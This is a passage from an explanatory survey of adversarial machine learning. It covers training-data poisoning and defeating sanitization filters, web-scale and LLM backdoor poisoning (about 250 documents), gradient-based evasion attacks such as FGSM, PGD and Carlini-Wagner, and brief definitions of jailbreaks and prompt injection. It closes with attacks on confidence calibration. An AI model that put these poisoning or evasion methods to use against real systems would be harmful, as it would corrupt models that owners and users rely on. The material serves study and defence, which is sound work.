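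A real owner has to estimate the means from data that may already contain poison. With 30% poison, an attacker could shift the estimated means, and so the filter, far enough to raise the error on MNIST-1-7 to 40%. With 5% or less, the data set remained safe. The guarantee also assumes that the filter removes little of importance from the clean data and that training loss is close to test loss. It requires a convex loss, which has no false minima where training can get stuck, so it doesn't cover neural networks. Steinhardt and colleagues recommended it for comparing defences at the design stage, because computing the limit requires clean data that an owner under attack doesn't have.

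### Poison that looks normal

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), the same three researchers, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, attacked five filters. Two were the distance filters just described. The other three each discarded a different kind of example: those far from their five nearest neighbours, those that a model trained on all the data fitted badly, and those that didn't follow the main patterns of variation in the data. Earlier attacks failed against these filters, mostly because the attacks' designers hadn't considered any defence.

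An attacker can get past a filter by placing the poisoned examples close together. In the one-feature example, the ten messages at 12 would pass the nearest-neighbour filter because each has nine others beside it. Koh and colleagues proved that clustering doesn't weaken attacks on common two-class linear models. An attacker can use copies of just two poisoned examples, one from each class, to produce any parameters that many different poisoned examples could produce. The proof assumes that the filter's limits stay fixed. An owner could delete exact duplicates, but an attacker could disguise them with a little random noise.

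The distance filters are harder to fool in this way, because a few per cent of poison hardly moves a class mean. For these, the attacker treats the filter's limits as constraints and looks for the most damaging examples inside them. To make the search faster, Koh and colleagues reversed its order. They first picked "decoy" parameters, a model that does badly on test data but still fits the clean training data fairly well. They found candidates by adding mislabelled test examples to the training data and training on the mixture. Then they looked for poisoned examples that satisfy

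(sum of training slopes from clean data at the decoy) + (sum from poisoned data at the decoy) = 0

Training stops where the total slope is zero, so a victim who trains on this mixture ends up with the decoy. The attacker can also require the decoy to fit the poisoned examples well, so that the filter that discards badly fitted examples keeps them. On the Enron emails, this method took 27 seconds to reach an error rate of 17%, while an improved version of the older gradient method took 286 minutes.

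The table gives the results for linear support vector machines when the attacker adds 3% poisoned data and the owner discards the most suspicious 5% of each class. The last column shows the error rate under the most successful attack, using whichever filter kept that attack's error rate lowest.

| Data | Training examples | Features | Error without poison | Error with 3% of poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
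| MNIST-1-7 | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7% | Almost unchanged |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.3% | 8% |
| Enron | 4,137 | 5,116 | 2.9% | 24% |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9% | 29% |

For Enron, 3% is about 124 emails. The damage was greatest on the data sets with more features than examples, which fits the explanation Steinhardt and colleagues gave for IMDB.

Koh and colleagues found that stronger regularisation, the penalty on complicated models, could make poisoning more damaging, even though it limits how far any one example can move the model. A heavily penalised model is too simple to fit the poisoned examples separately, so its whole decision boundary shifts towards them.

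These attackers had the considerable advantage of knowing the clean training data, the test set and the owner's training procedure. When the owner used a different loss function or training algorithm, the filter for badly fitted examples caught more of the poison from all three attacks that Koh and colleagues developed. The filters were also automatic, and a person might well notice an email whose words form no sentences. The results still show that an outlier filter is not a sufficient defence for text, because it relies on bad examples arising independently and an attacker can coordinate them.

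### Would the owner notice?

A common objection to quality attacks is that they are easy to notice. An owner who sees accuracy fall won't deploy the model, or will go back to the previous one. In the one-feature example, the poisoned filter misses about 16 of the 100 spam messages in its training data and labels all ten poisoned messages as spam. Its error on the training data is about 12%, higher than the 8.0% on clean mail. An owner whose last filter had an error of 2.3% would know something was wrong.

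But an owner building a first model has no earlier figure for comparison and may conclude that the task is hard. Even an owner who notices the drop has to find the cause, and the poison may look like ordinary data. Some attacks can also succeed after being noticed. The dictionary attack, for example, succeeds when users give up on the filter.

Zahálka (2023), in *Trainwreck*, accepts part of the objection. He considers most poisoning too brutal to serve as economic sabotage, and proposes that a saboteur would maximise

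total damage = loss of accuracy × time until the owner fixes it

A bigger loss doesn't last as long, because it gets a faster response. A 40-point loss that lasts two days totals 80 point-days, while a 3-point loss that lasts sixty days totals 180. An owner may well attribute a 3-point loss to poorly chosen settings and spend weeks adjusting them.

His attack, also called Trainwreck, lets the attacker choose the size of the loss. It assumes the attacker can download an image collection from the victim's computers and put back an altered copy. The attacker first measures which classes resemble each other, using features from a publicly available model. The attacker then trains a substitute classifier and computes, for each class under attack, one faint pattern that makes the classifier misclassify its images as the most similar class. The attacker adds the pattern to as many training images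 as the desired loss requires. No pixel changes by more than 8 of its 255 brightness levels, and the number of images in each class stays the same because a changed count would be easy to notice.

Zahálka tested this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs, with three types of network, one already trained on other images. He reports that the attack did at least as much damage as the best earlier poisoning methods, and that the attacker did not need to know which network the victim would use. This result weakens the suggestion from 2017 that deep networks resist poisoning, although his attacker can alter existing images throughout the collection, while Muñoz-González and colleagues added only ten images.

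A simple defence is to keep hashes of the files and a spare copy of the data somewhere safe. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing a single pixel changes it, so the owner can detect the swap and restore the data. The objection is right about large losses when an owner has a trusted test set and an older model, but weak against small losses that have an innocent explanation. Hashes can also catch tampering that causes these small losses if it happens after the owner collects the data, but they can't reveal poison that was already there.

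### Getting at real training data

Muñoz-González and colleagues give PDFRate as an example of a system that invites contributions from users. This online service checked PDF files for malware and let users confirm or correct its verdicts. A user could have gradually poisoned it by repeatedly submitting false corrections. Unlike the sender of a spam email, this user would have controlled the labels.

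The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day, after users had got it to post racist and other abusive messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability that it didn't describe in detail. Some of the worst posts came from users telling Tay to repeat their words, which requires no learning. So although people often cite Tay as an example of poisoning, it is poor evidence about how much poisoned data it takes to damage a model. It does show how quickly strangers will misuse a system that is open to them.

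Large models train on more web material than anyone can check by hand. Big image collections are often distributed as lists of web addresses, and everyone who uses a list downloads the images separately. Some of the addresses are on expired domains, and whoever buys one of these domains can serve any image to later downloaders. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images.

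They also described an attack on Wikipedia, which publishes copies of its text at predictable times. An attacker who edits an article just before it is copied can get false text into the copy, even if a volunteer corrects the live article minutes later. They estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of articles this way, although that would take so many edits at once that somebody would probably notice.

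The $60 buys 0.01% of the data, 300 times less than the 3% in Koh and colleagues' experiments, and the price would rise steeply as the cheap domains ran out. Carlini and colleagues were mainly concerned with targeted attacks and backdoors, for which 0.01% can be enough. Their costing suggests that access to training data is cheap, but it doesn't show that an outsider could afford to make a large model worse in general. One defence they proposed is to publish a hash with each address, so that downloaders can reject anything that has changed, though this also discards images that a website has merely resized.

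People can also use data poisoning to protect their work from models that would train on it, which Zahálka describes as its main practical use. Nightshade, a tool that Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago presented in 2023, alters an artist's picture so that it looks much the same to people, but a model that trains on it associates the caption with something else. Altered pictures of dogs, for example, might teach the model to draw a cat when asked for a dog. Fewer than 100 altered pictures were enough to spoil one prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator. So few are enough because even a huge collection contains relatively few pictures of any one subject, and the altered pictures have to counteract only those.

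A single use of Nightshade is a targeted attack, since it spoils a model's images of one subject and those related to it. Shan and colleagues found that when they attacked many subjects at once, the model lost its general ability to produce meaningful images, so the combined effect was that of a quality attack. Nightshade is meant to make unlicensed pictures expensive to use, so it can deter their use without ruining any particular model. Companies that train image generators have little reason to reveal whether it has damaged theirs.

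### Large language models

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tested backdoor attacks on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens (word fragments). About 250 poisoned documents had a similar effect on all of them, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For backdoors, this contradicts the general assumption that an attacker needs a certain percentage of the training data, which for a large language model would be an enormous amount of text.

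This number shouldn't be applied to quality attacks. A backdoor responds to a trigger that rarely occurs in clean text, so training on clean text does little to weaken it. An attacker who wants to make the model worse at everything has to counteract all the clean text on ordinary subjects. If that takes a fixed share of the training data, as in the experiments on linear models, a 3% share of 260 billion tokens would be 7.8 billion tokens. Nightshade suggests that the share may matter less for rare subjects, where there is little clean material to outweigh.

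*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of models that handle images as well as text, separates the two kinds of attack in the same way. Its examples of poisoning that lowers overall performance are label-flipping attacks from 2012 and 2021. The survey groups defences by whether they act before, during or after training. Defences before training remove suspicious examples, and those during training limit the influence of poison. Defences after training detect or repair a poisoned model, and need access to its parameters and a small set of clean data. For a large language model, defences before training are the hardest to apply thoroughly, because the owner has to search billions of tokens for poison that may look like ordinary text.

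## From 2013: attacks on the inputs of a finished system

Good-word attacks on spam filters were an early form of evasion, but the methods for choosing the words relied on a linear model, in which each word adds a fixed amount to the score. In 2013, two groups independently found that they could use the slope of a model's score to carry out the same kind of attack on neural networks and other models with curved boundaries.

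### Two ways to state the problem

Let x be the original input, y its true label and x′ the altered input. The attacker can set a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed, and do as much harm as possible within it:

maximise loss(x′, y), subject to: distance(x, x′) ≤ ε

Or the attacker can insist on a wrong label and look for the smallest change that produces one:

minimise distance(x, x′), subject to: label(x′) ≠ y

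In *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), Cinà, Pintor and colleagues call these fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks. In both, x′ must remain a valid input, so a pixel can't become brighter than white.

The distance is usually one of three norms. L∞ is the largest change to any single feature, L2 is the straight-line distance between the two inputs, and L0 is the number of features that differ.

The spam message at (1.5, 0.5) had a score of 2·x1 − x2 = 2.5. An attacker who may change each feature by at most e should lower x1 by e and raise x2 by e, which gives

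2(1.5 − e) − (0.5 + e) = 2.5 − 3e

With e = 0.84, the score is −0.02 and p is 0.495, so the message goes to the inbox. A budget of 0.5 would lower p without changing the classification, so that would be a confidence attack. The smallest L∞ change that gets the message through is 2.5/3, or about 0.833. An attacker who minimises L2 instead moves the message straight towards the boundary and reaches it at (0.5, 1), a distance of 1.12. Under L0, changing one feature is enough, because lowering x1 to 0.25 brings the score to zero. The best change therefore depends on the norm, which is a proxy for how undesirable the changes are to the attacker.

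When a model has more than two classes, the attacker must also decide which error to aim for. Biggio and Roli distinguish an error-generic attack, which maximises

(highest score among the wrong classes) − (score of the true class)

from an error-specific attack, which maximises

(score of the chosen class) − (highest score among the other classes)

Suppose an image model gives a photograph a score of 3 for cat, 2.5 for dog and −1 for lorry. An attacker who will accept any wrong label has to close a gap of 0.5, while one who wants "lorry" has to close a gap of 4.

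### Malicious PDFs and handwritten digits

Biggio and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in 2013, used the fixed-budget form. They wanted the altered input to go well past the boundary, because an owner who moves the threshold slightly can catch an input that only just crosses it. Their attack computes the gradient, the list of slopes of the score with respect to each feature, and moves the input a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest. If the step goes outside the budget, the attack moves the input back to the budget's edge. It then recomputes the gradient and repeats until the score stops falling.

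They mainly tested the attack on a detector of malicious PDF files, which counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file's structure. Removing an object from a PDF can break the file, but adding one is easy, so they let the attacker only raise the counts. They set each detector to raise a false alarm on 0.5% of harmless files. With 5 to 10 added keywords, almost every malicious file got past a linear support vector machine. The gradient of a linear model is the same everywhere, so the attack kept adding the keyword whose weight helped most until its count reached the cap of 100, then moved on to the next.

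An attacker who built a substitute detector from 100 sample files, labelled by the real one, did only slightly worse than an attacker who knew the real detector's parameters.

In a simpler demonstration, they made a linear classifier mistake a handwritten 3 for a 7. They limited the total change to 5,000 brightness levels, about 2.5% of the range available across the image's 784 pixels. The altered image only weakly resembled a 7.

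Neural networks seemed much harder to evade, partly because of a weakness in the attack. A network's score can be almost flat far from the boundary, which leaves the attack without a slope to follow. Biggio and colleagues added a term to the objective that rewards similarity to known harmless files, and the attack then worked considerably better on networks.

Šrndić and Laskov made a similar mistake in the same year. They tested a PDF detector with a curved boundary against the most aggressive evasion they could think of, and only 0.025% of malicious files got through. They suspected that the curved boundary was protecting the detector. Biggio and Roli report that the two later used the gradient attack to show that such detectors were vulnerable.

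### Changes too small to see

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) came from outside security research. According to Biggio and Roli, the researchers wanted to find out what image networks had learned, and looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter a network's answer. They expected to see a different background or shape, but the changes were invisible, and the researchers could use them to give the network's prediction almost any value. They called the altered images "adversarial examples".

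They used the minimum-norm form. A hard condition on the label is difficult to optimise, so they replaced it with a penalty:

minimise c · distance(x, x′)² + loss(x′, chosen label)

They solved this for several values of c and kept the closest image that the network misclassified. Each image took a lengthy optimisation.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the search to a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

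x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

The sign function replaces each slope with +1 or −1, so every feature moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. For the spam message, the loss is −ln(p) and its gradient is −(1 − p) times the weights, or (−0.152, 0.076). The signs are −1 and +1, so x1 falls by ε and x2 rises by ε, which is the move that gave 2.5 − 3e.

The filter also illustrates their explanation of why such small changes work. Under an L∞ budget, an attacker can lower the score by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and that sum grows with the number of features. The two-feature filter needed a change of 0.833 per feature. Suppose another filter has 1,000 features, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, and gives a message the same score of 2.5. A change of 0.025 per feature is enough, because 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.025 = 2.5. If the attacker chose the directions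 at random, most of the effects would cancel and the score would typically move by only about 0.08. A model can therefore cope well with random noise and still fail under a much fainter pattern designed for it.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because networks behave nearly linearly, which engineers design them to do so that they are easy to train. Many people had instead blamed the complicated curves in a network's boundary. The evidence for the linear explanation is mixed. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, followed the straight line from each of 1,000 images to its adversarial version and found that the score of the wrong class rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) divides such lines into the exact pieces on which a network is linear.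 The original and adversarial images lay on different pieces, and there were many more pieces in the fast gradient sign direction than in a random one. That rules out the strict version of the explanation, in which both images lie on one linear piece. A looser version could still be true, because a network's output can be nearly linear overall even when it is made of many short linear pieces.

### Stronger searches, and a defence that failed

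One step is enough against a linear filter because its slope never changes. A network's slope does change, so a long step may overshoot or end up going the wrong way. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many short steps of size α and recomputes the slope each time:

next x = clip(current x + α · sign(gradient of the loss at the current x))

If a feature has moved more than ε from its original value, the clip function moves it back to the limit. The search usually starts from a random point within the budget. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes the fast gradient sign method as the one-step version of this search. Biggio and Roli point out that the 2013 PDF attack already moved its inputs back to the edge of a budget in this way.

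Carlini and Wagner returned to the smallest change. Their attack uses logits, the raw class scores before the network turns them into probabilities. It solves

minimise distance(x, x′)² + c · max(highest other logit − logit of the chosen class, −κ)

The second term falls as the chosen class's score catches up with the other classes' scores, and stops falling once it leads by κ. When κ is zero, the wrong label is enough, while a larger κ requires a confident error. The constant c sets the weight of the error relative to the size of the change, and the attack searches for the smallest c that succeeds. For the spam message with κ = 0, setting c to 0.5 lowers the score only to 1.25, while setting it to 1 lowers the score to zero, at the same point (0.5, 1) as before.

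They tried seven versions of the second term. The usual choice, the loss that networks minimise in training, performed worst. The changes found with the best version were about a third as large. They then compared attacks that had to produce a randomly chosen wrong label. The table shows how often each attack succeeded and, in brackets, the average L∞ change among its successes, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

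| Attack | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 42% (0.26) | 51% (0.029) | 2% (0.064) |
| The same in many small steps | 100% (0.19) | 100% (0.014) | 99% (0.01) |
| Carlini and Wagner | 100% (0.16) | 100% (0.013) | 100% (0.006) |

On ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, they could get any label they wanted by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel's value.

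Their main target was defensive distillation, then one of the most promising defences. The owner trains a network, uses its output probabilities as labels to train a second network of the same size, and deploys the second one. The owner divides the logits by a constant T, called the temperature, while training both networks, but not after deployment. Earlier tests had found that defensive distillation cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

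Multiplying the example filter's weights by 100 shows what the temperature does. The boundary stays where it was, because 200·x1 − 100·x2 is zero at the same points as 2·x1 − x2. But the spam message now has a score of 250, and p is so close to 1 that a computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers rounds the gradient of the loss to zero. An attack that follows that gradient can't make any progress, even though the message is as close to the boundary as before.

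Carlini and Wagner found the same effect in the distilled networks. At T = 100, the average total size of the logits rose from 5.8 to 482. Their own attacks used the logits directly and succeeded every time, but they needed somewhat larger changes. The average L2 distance rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, raising the temperature had practically no effect on that distance, although it had steadily reduced the success of the older attacks. Carlini and Wagner could not explain why the fast gradient sign method still failed after they corrected for the temperature.

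### Attacks without the parameters

All of these searches use gradients, which an outsider can't compute directly. If the system returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradients by making small changes to the input and measuring how the scores change. The Square attack doesn't use gradients. It adds random square patches to an image and keeps those that move the scores toward an error. If the system returns only a label, the attacker can still search for the boundary between labels by trial and error, as Lowd and Meek did with spam filters.

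An attacker can instead attack a substitute model and rely on transfer, the tendency of an input that fools one model to fool others. Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples often carried over to networks with a different number of layers, and even to networks trained on different images. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) connects this with Goodfellow and colleagues' finding that adversarial examples fill broad, continuous regions, not the small isolated pockets researchers had expected. An attacker who aims for a broad region doesn't need to know exactly where the real model's boundary lies.

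Pushing an image well past the boundary also makes it more likely to fool other networks. Carlini and Wagner trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST and attacked one of them. As they raised κ from 0 to 20, the share of their images that also fooled the other network rose steadily to nearly 100%. Fooling a distilled network with images built against an ordinary one required a κ of 40. They recommended that anyone proposing a defence check for transfer, because it can expose a defence that merely hides the gradient.

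The security company Proofpoint attached its spam filter's scores to the headers of the emails it scanned. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers sent the service a large number of emails, collected the scores, trained a substitute model on them, and used it to design messages that evaded the original. Graham-Cumming had used web bugs to get feedback on a filter in 2004, but Proofpoint's filter supplied the feedback in the email headers.

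### Training on altered inputs

The main defence is adversarial training, in which the owner attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct labels for the altered inputs. Szegedy and colleagues had considered this, but their search was too slow to run inside a training loop. The fast gradient sign method made it affordable. Madry and colleagues wrote the aim as one problem inside another:

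choose θ to minimise the average, over training examples, of [ the highest loss(x′, y) with distance(x, x′) ≤ ε ]

For each batch of examples, the owner runs an attack such as PGD against the current parameters, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered examples. The inner problem of finding the alterations that most increase the loss cannot be solved exactly for a network, so how well the defence works depends on the attack used in training.

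This usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. In the example filter, training on disguised spam would reduce the weight on x2, because spammers can easily add good words. But those words are also evidence that a message is legitimate, so the new filter would block more ordinary mail. Eykholt and colleagues measured this loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a common type of network and an L∞ budget of 8 out of 255 brightness levels.

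| Training | No attack | PGD | Square attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.07% | 2.25% | 42.67% |
| Adversarial | 82.60% | 51.59% | 81.32% |

Adversarial training therefore lowered clean accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and PGD could still make the network misclassify almost half of the images. The network did much better against an attacker who could only query it.

Meymani and Razavi-Far (2025), in *Divided We Fall*, try to avoid this drawback by combining nine networks. They train one on clean images, four on fast gradient sign images and four on PGD images, then train all nine together with a component that sets how much weight each network gets for a given input. They report clean accuracy above 90% and better resistance than earlier combinations of networks. However, they test against the same two families of attack used in training, so the results may overstate how well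 the defence resists other attacks.

Researchers have good reason to be cautious about such results. According to Eykholt and colleagues, Athalye and colleagues examined many published defences and found that most, like distillation, only obscured the gradient, so a determined attacker could get round them easily.

The tests can also be faulty. Cinà and colleagues compared 102 implementations of attacks on nine networks, giving each the same number of queries. For each network, they found the lowest accuracy that any attack had achieved at each budget. They then scored each attack by how close it came to the resulting curve, with 100% as a perfect match. An automatic version of PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 when run from one software library and 26% when run from another, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. The causes included small details such as the number of restarts and the choice of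 loss. An owner who used the weaker version could conclude that a fragile model was safe.

Eykholt and colleagues used the same toolbox to run ordinary PGD attacks. The low score therefore doesn't apply directly to their results, but it is a reason to treat 51.59% as an upper estimate of that network's robustness.

### Do real attackers need small changes?

Most of this research assumes that the attacker must keep the change very small. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) looked for real situations where this was true and found none. A spammer can rewrite a whole message, and someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter can crop it or add a border. Neither has to make the result indistinguishable from a particular original.

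They also asked how common attacks must be before a defence is worth its cost in clean accuracy. For one defended model, the answer was at least 7.1% of the time, and only if the attackers kept to the assumed budget. The same calculation works for Eykholt and colleagues' figures. Adversarial training loses 10.5 points on clean images and gains 49.3 under PGD, so it breaks even when the share of attacked inputs is

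10.5 / (10.5 + 49.3) ≈ 0.175

If every error is equally bad, more than one input in six would have to be an attack. That share could be much lower where missing an attack is far worse than making an ordinary mistake, as it may be with malware.

Eykholt and colleagues object more to the access researchers assume attackers have than to the size of the change. They examine a 2023 attack on a system that flags suspicious access to hospital records, in which the attacker is a doctor or nurse who knows the detection model's parameters and at least part of the access log. The attacker makes extra requests to provide cover for the real one. With the whole log, the attacker could always hide these extra requests, but with partial knowledge this worked only 25% of the time. Even the partial version assumed knowledge of about 24,700 requests a week, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe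 about 140. Anyone with that much access could probably bypass the detector.

Evidence from actual attackers supports them. They cite a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of phishing pages that a deployed detector had encountered. A few pages contained tricks aimed at the detector, but these were blurring, cropping and misspelling, and none matched a published attack. In 2018, fraudsters in China beat a facial recognition system by modifying a phone to bypass its camera and feed the system lifelike video made from photographs.

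Researchers who study small changes have several answers. Biggio and Roli agree that a real attacker has no reason to make the smallest possible change, and regard such changes as a way to measure how sensitive a model is. To assess security, they recommend raising the budget step by step and plotting how accuracy falls. When they tested a humanoid robot's vision system this way, a defence that rejected unfamiliar inputs worked for small changes but failed for larger ones. Carlini and Wagner defend the assumption of full access by arguing that attackers can train substitutes. The PDF attack also shows that a budget can represent a practical limit. Its budget was the number of keywords added, and the altered file did not have to be indistinguishable from the original.

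The two sides partly answer different questions. A model that fails under tiny changes will also fail against an attacker who can make those changes and larger ones, so a failed test is informative even if no criminal would attack that way. Passing gives much less assurance, because the test covers only attackers who keep their changes within the tested limit. Gilmer and colleagues' criticism therefore applies most strongly to defences whose only claimed benefit is a better score against small-norm changes.

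Eykholt and colleagues would rather have owners protect the whole system. Trial-and-error attacks send many nearly identical inputs in a row, which ordinary users rarely do. Their detector stores the last 50 queries and raises an alarm when a new one is too similar to one of them. All 100 simulated PGD attacks on the adversarially trained network eventually succeeded without the detector, and 7 succeeded with it. Attackers could hide by sending ordinary images between the suspicious ones, and almost always succeeded once they sent enough, but this took more queries and they had to guess how many the detector stored. The detector doesn't help against someone who prepares the attack on a stolen copy or a substitute, because the owner may then see only the final input.

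### Inputs to language models

Language models are also open to evasion, because users write their input. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model gives an answer its developers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider puts instructions into a web page or document, and the model follows them while working on that material for somebody else. Both are evasion attacks in the sense used here, because they take place after training and aim at a particular output. Eykholt and colleagues also consider evasion still relevant to large language models.

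The mathematics carries over less well to text. An attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount but can only replace a word with another word, and so can't simply follow the gradient. Biggio and colleagues had the same difficulty with keyword counts, and chose the permitted change that best matched the gradient. A perturbation budget also makes little sense for a jailbreak, since there is no original message that the request must resemble, and the attacker may be the only person who reads it. There also isn't always a true label to compare the answer with. Whether an attack has succeeded depends on what the developer meant the model to refuse, and people can disagree about individual answers.

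## From 2016: attacks on confidence scores

An attacker can leave a model's answer alone and change only the confidence score that comes with it. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, which appeared in print in 2016, put this first in a list of four goals for someone who alters the inputs of a finished network. The list runs from the easiest goal to the hardest:

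- Confidence reduction lowers the score of the network's answer, so that the class becomes ambiguous.
- Misclassification produces any wrong class.
- Targeted misclassification produces an input of any kind that the network puts in a chosen class, such as a pattern of speckles that it labels as a digit.
- Source-to-target misclassification starts from one particular input, such as an image of a 3, and makes the network put it in one particular class, such as 7.

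Chakraborty and colleagues illustrate the first goal with a stop sign that a network still recognises, but with less confidence. Papernot and colleagues designed their attack for the fourth goal. It succeeded 97% of the time on handwritten digits and altered about 4% of the pixels. Other researchers also focused on causing wrong labels, and the 2018 survey *Adversarial Examples* noted that the literature had not explored confidence reduction.

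### Calibration and its error

To measure how far a model's confidence scores are from the share of its answers that turn out right, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, for example 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1. They then compute the *expected calibration error*:

ECE = Σ over bins of (answers in the bin / n) × |accuracy in the bin − mean confidence in the bin|

where n is the total number of answers. Suppose that a model gives 100 answers with a mean confidence of 0.90, all in one bin, and that 90 of them are right. The error is |0.90 − 0.90|, or 0. An attacker then alters the inputs so that the mean confidence falls to 0.60 while every answer stays the same. The answers are now in a lower bin, 90 of them are still right, and the error is |0.90 − 0.60|, or 0.30. An owner who checks only accuracy sees 90% both times.

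The measure doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so a model that is too confident by 0.1 gets the same figure as one that is too cautious by 0.1. It also doesn't show whether the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that assigns every answer a confidence of 0.90 and gets 90% of them right has an error of zero, but its scores can't help anyone find the mistakes.

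### A filter with a human reviewer

Suppose the owner of the two-feature spam filter deletes messages automatically when p is 0.9 or more, and has a person review those with a p between 0.5 and 0.9. The message at (1.5, 0.5) has a p of 0.924, so the filter deletes it. If the spammer lowers x1 by 0.11 and raises x2 by 0.11, the score becomes 2.5 − 3 × 0.11 = 2.17 and p becomes 0.898. The label is still "spam", but now a person has to review the message. Evasion, which would get the message into the inbox, needs a change of 0.833 per feature, about eight times as much.

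Each such message wastes a few seconds of the reviewer's time, so ten thousand could make review impossible. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller et al., 2024) describes this as an attack on availability. Its example is a hospital system that uses a model's uncertainty to decide whether a patient needs more tests. An attacker with no medical knowledge can overload the hospital with unnecessary tests by raising the uncertainty for every patient.

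The owner could lower the threshold for automatic deletion to 0.85. The spammer would then need a change of about 0.26 per feature, but the filter would also delete more legitimate mail without review.

An attacker can also push confidence up, so that a doubtful case skips review. Ledda and colleagues class this as an attack on integrity. A legitimate message with a p of 0.8 would normally go to the reviewer, who would release it. A change of 0.28 per feature in the other direction raises p above 0.9, and the filter deletes the message without review. The attacker would have to alter somebody else's mail, which few spammers can do.

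### Making a model surest of its mistakes

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, attacked the way confidence scores rank a model's answers. They considered systems that act only on a model's most confident answers, such as a lender that grants loans only to the applicants its model considers most likely to repay. *Coverage* is the share of inputs on which such a system acts, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those inputs. If the scores are useful, the risk falls as the system acts on fewer inputs, so the average risk over all levels of coverage measures how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

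The ACE attack computes the slope of the confidence score with respect to each pixel. It then changes the image in one step that lowers the score if the model's answer is right, or raises it if the answer is wrong. If the step changes the label, the attack halves the step and tries again, up to 15 times. If the label still changes, the attack leaves the image as it was, so accuracy can't change.

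They tested ACE on five networks with the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. In the black-box version, the attacker could see only the labels the real network gave, and took the slopes from ten substitute ResNet50 networks. The table shows the average selective risk for three budgets, which are measured on a pixel scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| Network | Error rate on all images | Average risk, no attack | Budget 0.0005 | Budget 0.005 | Budget 0.05 |
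|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 24.0% | 7.0% | 14.2% | 43.7% | 45.7% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 22.3% | 6.9% | 7.9% | 18.5% | 30.1% |
| MobileNetV2 | 28.2% | 9.0% | 10.4% | 23.7% | 31.8% |
| DenseNet161 | 22.9% | 6.7% | 8.1% | 21.0% | 36.0% |
| VGG16 | 26.5% | 8.1% | 9.4% | 20.8% | 29.8% |

If the scores carried no information, the average risk would equal the error rate on all images. With the largest budget, all five networks did worse than that, so a user would have been better off choosing at random which answers to accept. ResNet50 reached this point at a budget of 0.005, slightly more than one of a pixel's 255 brightness levels. The attack probably needed such a small budget because the substitutes were the same type of network.

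A white-box attacker did more damage. With a budget of 0.005 against EfficientNetB0, almost all of the 20% of answers with the highest confidence were wrong. That is close to the worst possible outcome, because only 22.3% of all answers were wrong.

More elaborate ways to estimate uncertainty helped somewhat. For an ensemble that averages the scores of five ResNet50 networks, the largest budget raised the average risk from 6.4% to 29.1% when the substitutes were of other types and to 38.1% when they were of the same type. Larger ensembles were more robust. SelectiveNet has a separate output that decides when to abstain. Its error rate on the small photographs it accepted was 0.67%. A white-box attack on the abstention output raised this to 7.7%, and an attack on the ordinary confidence score raised it to 8.3%.

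Galil and El-Yaniv argue that a lender who monitors accuracy would not notice ACE, which is true of accuracy over all applicants. But the error rate among approved applicants rises sharply, so a lender who tracked defaults would eventually notice, though perhaps only after months of bad loans.

An attacker using ACE also has to know which answers are right. Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge this and suggest that the attacker could use another accurate model as a guide, or could ignore correctness and raise the confidence of every "approve" while lowering that of every "reject". Either way, the attacker must be able to alter many people's applications, because someone who controls only one can move it up the ranking but can't rearrange the rest.

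### Four calibration attacks

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, aimed at the match between scores and accuracy. Let k be the class that the model predicts for the original input and p_k its probability. They defined two basic attacks:

- An *underconfidence attack* minimises p_k(x′) − (highest probability of any other class).
- An *overconfidence attack* minimises 1 − p_k(x′).

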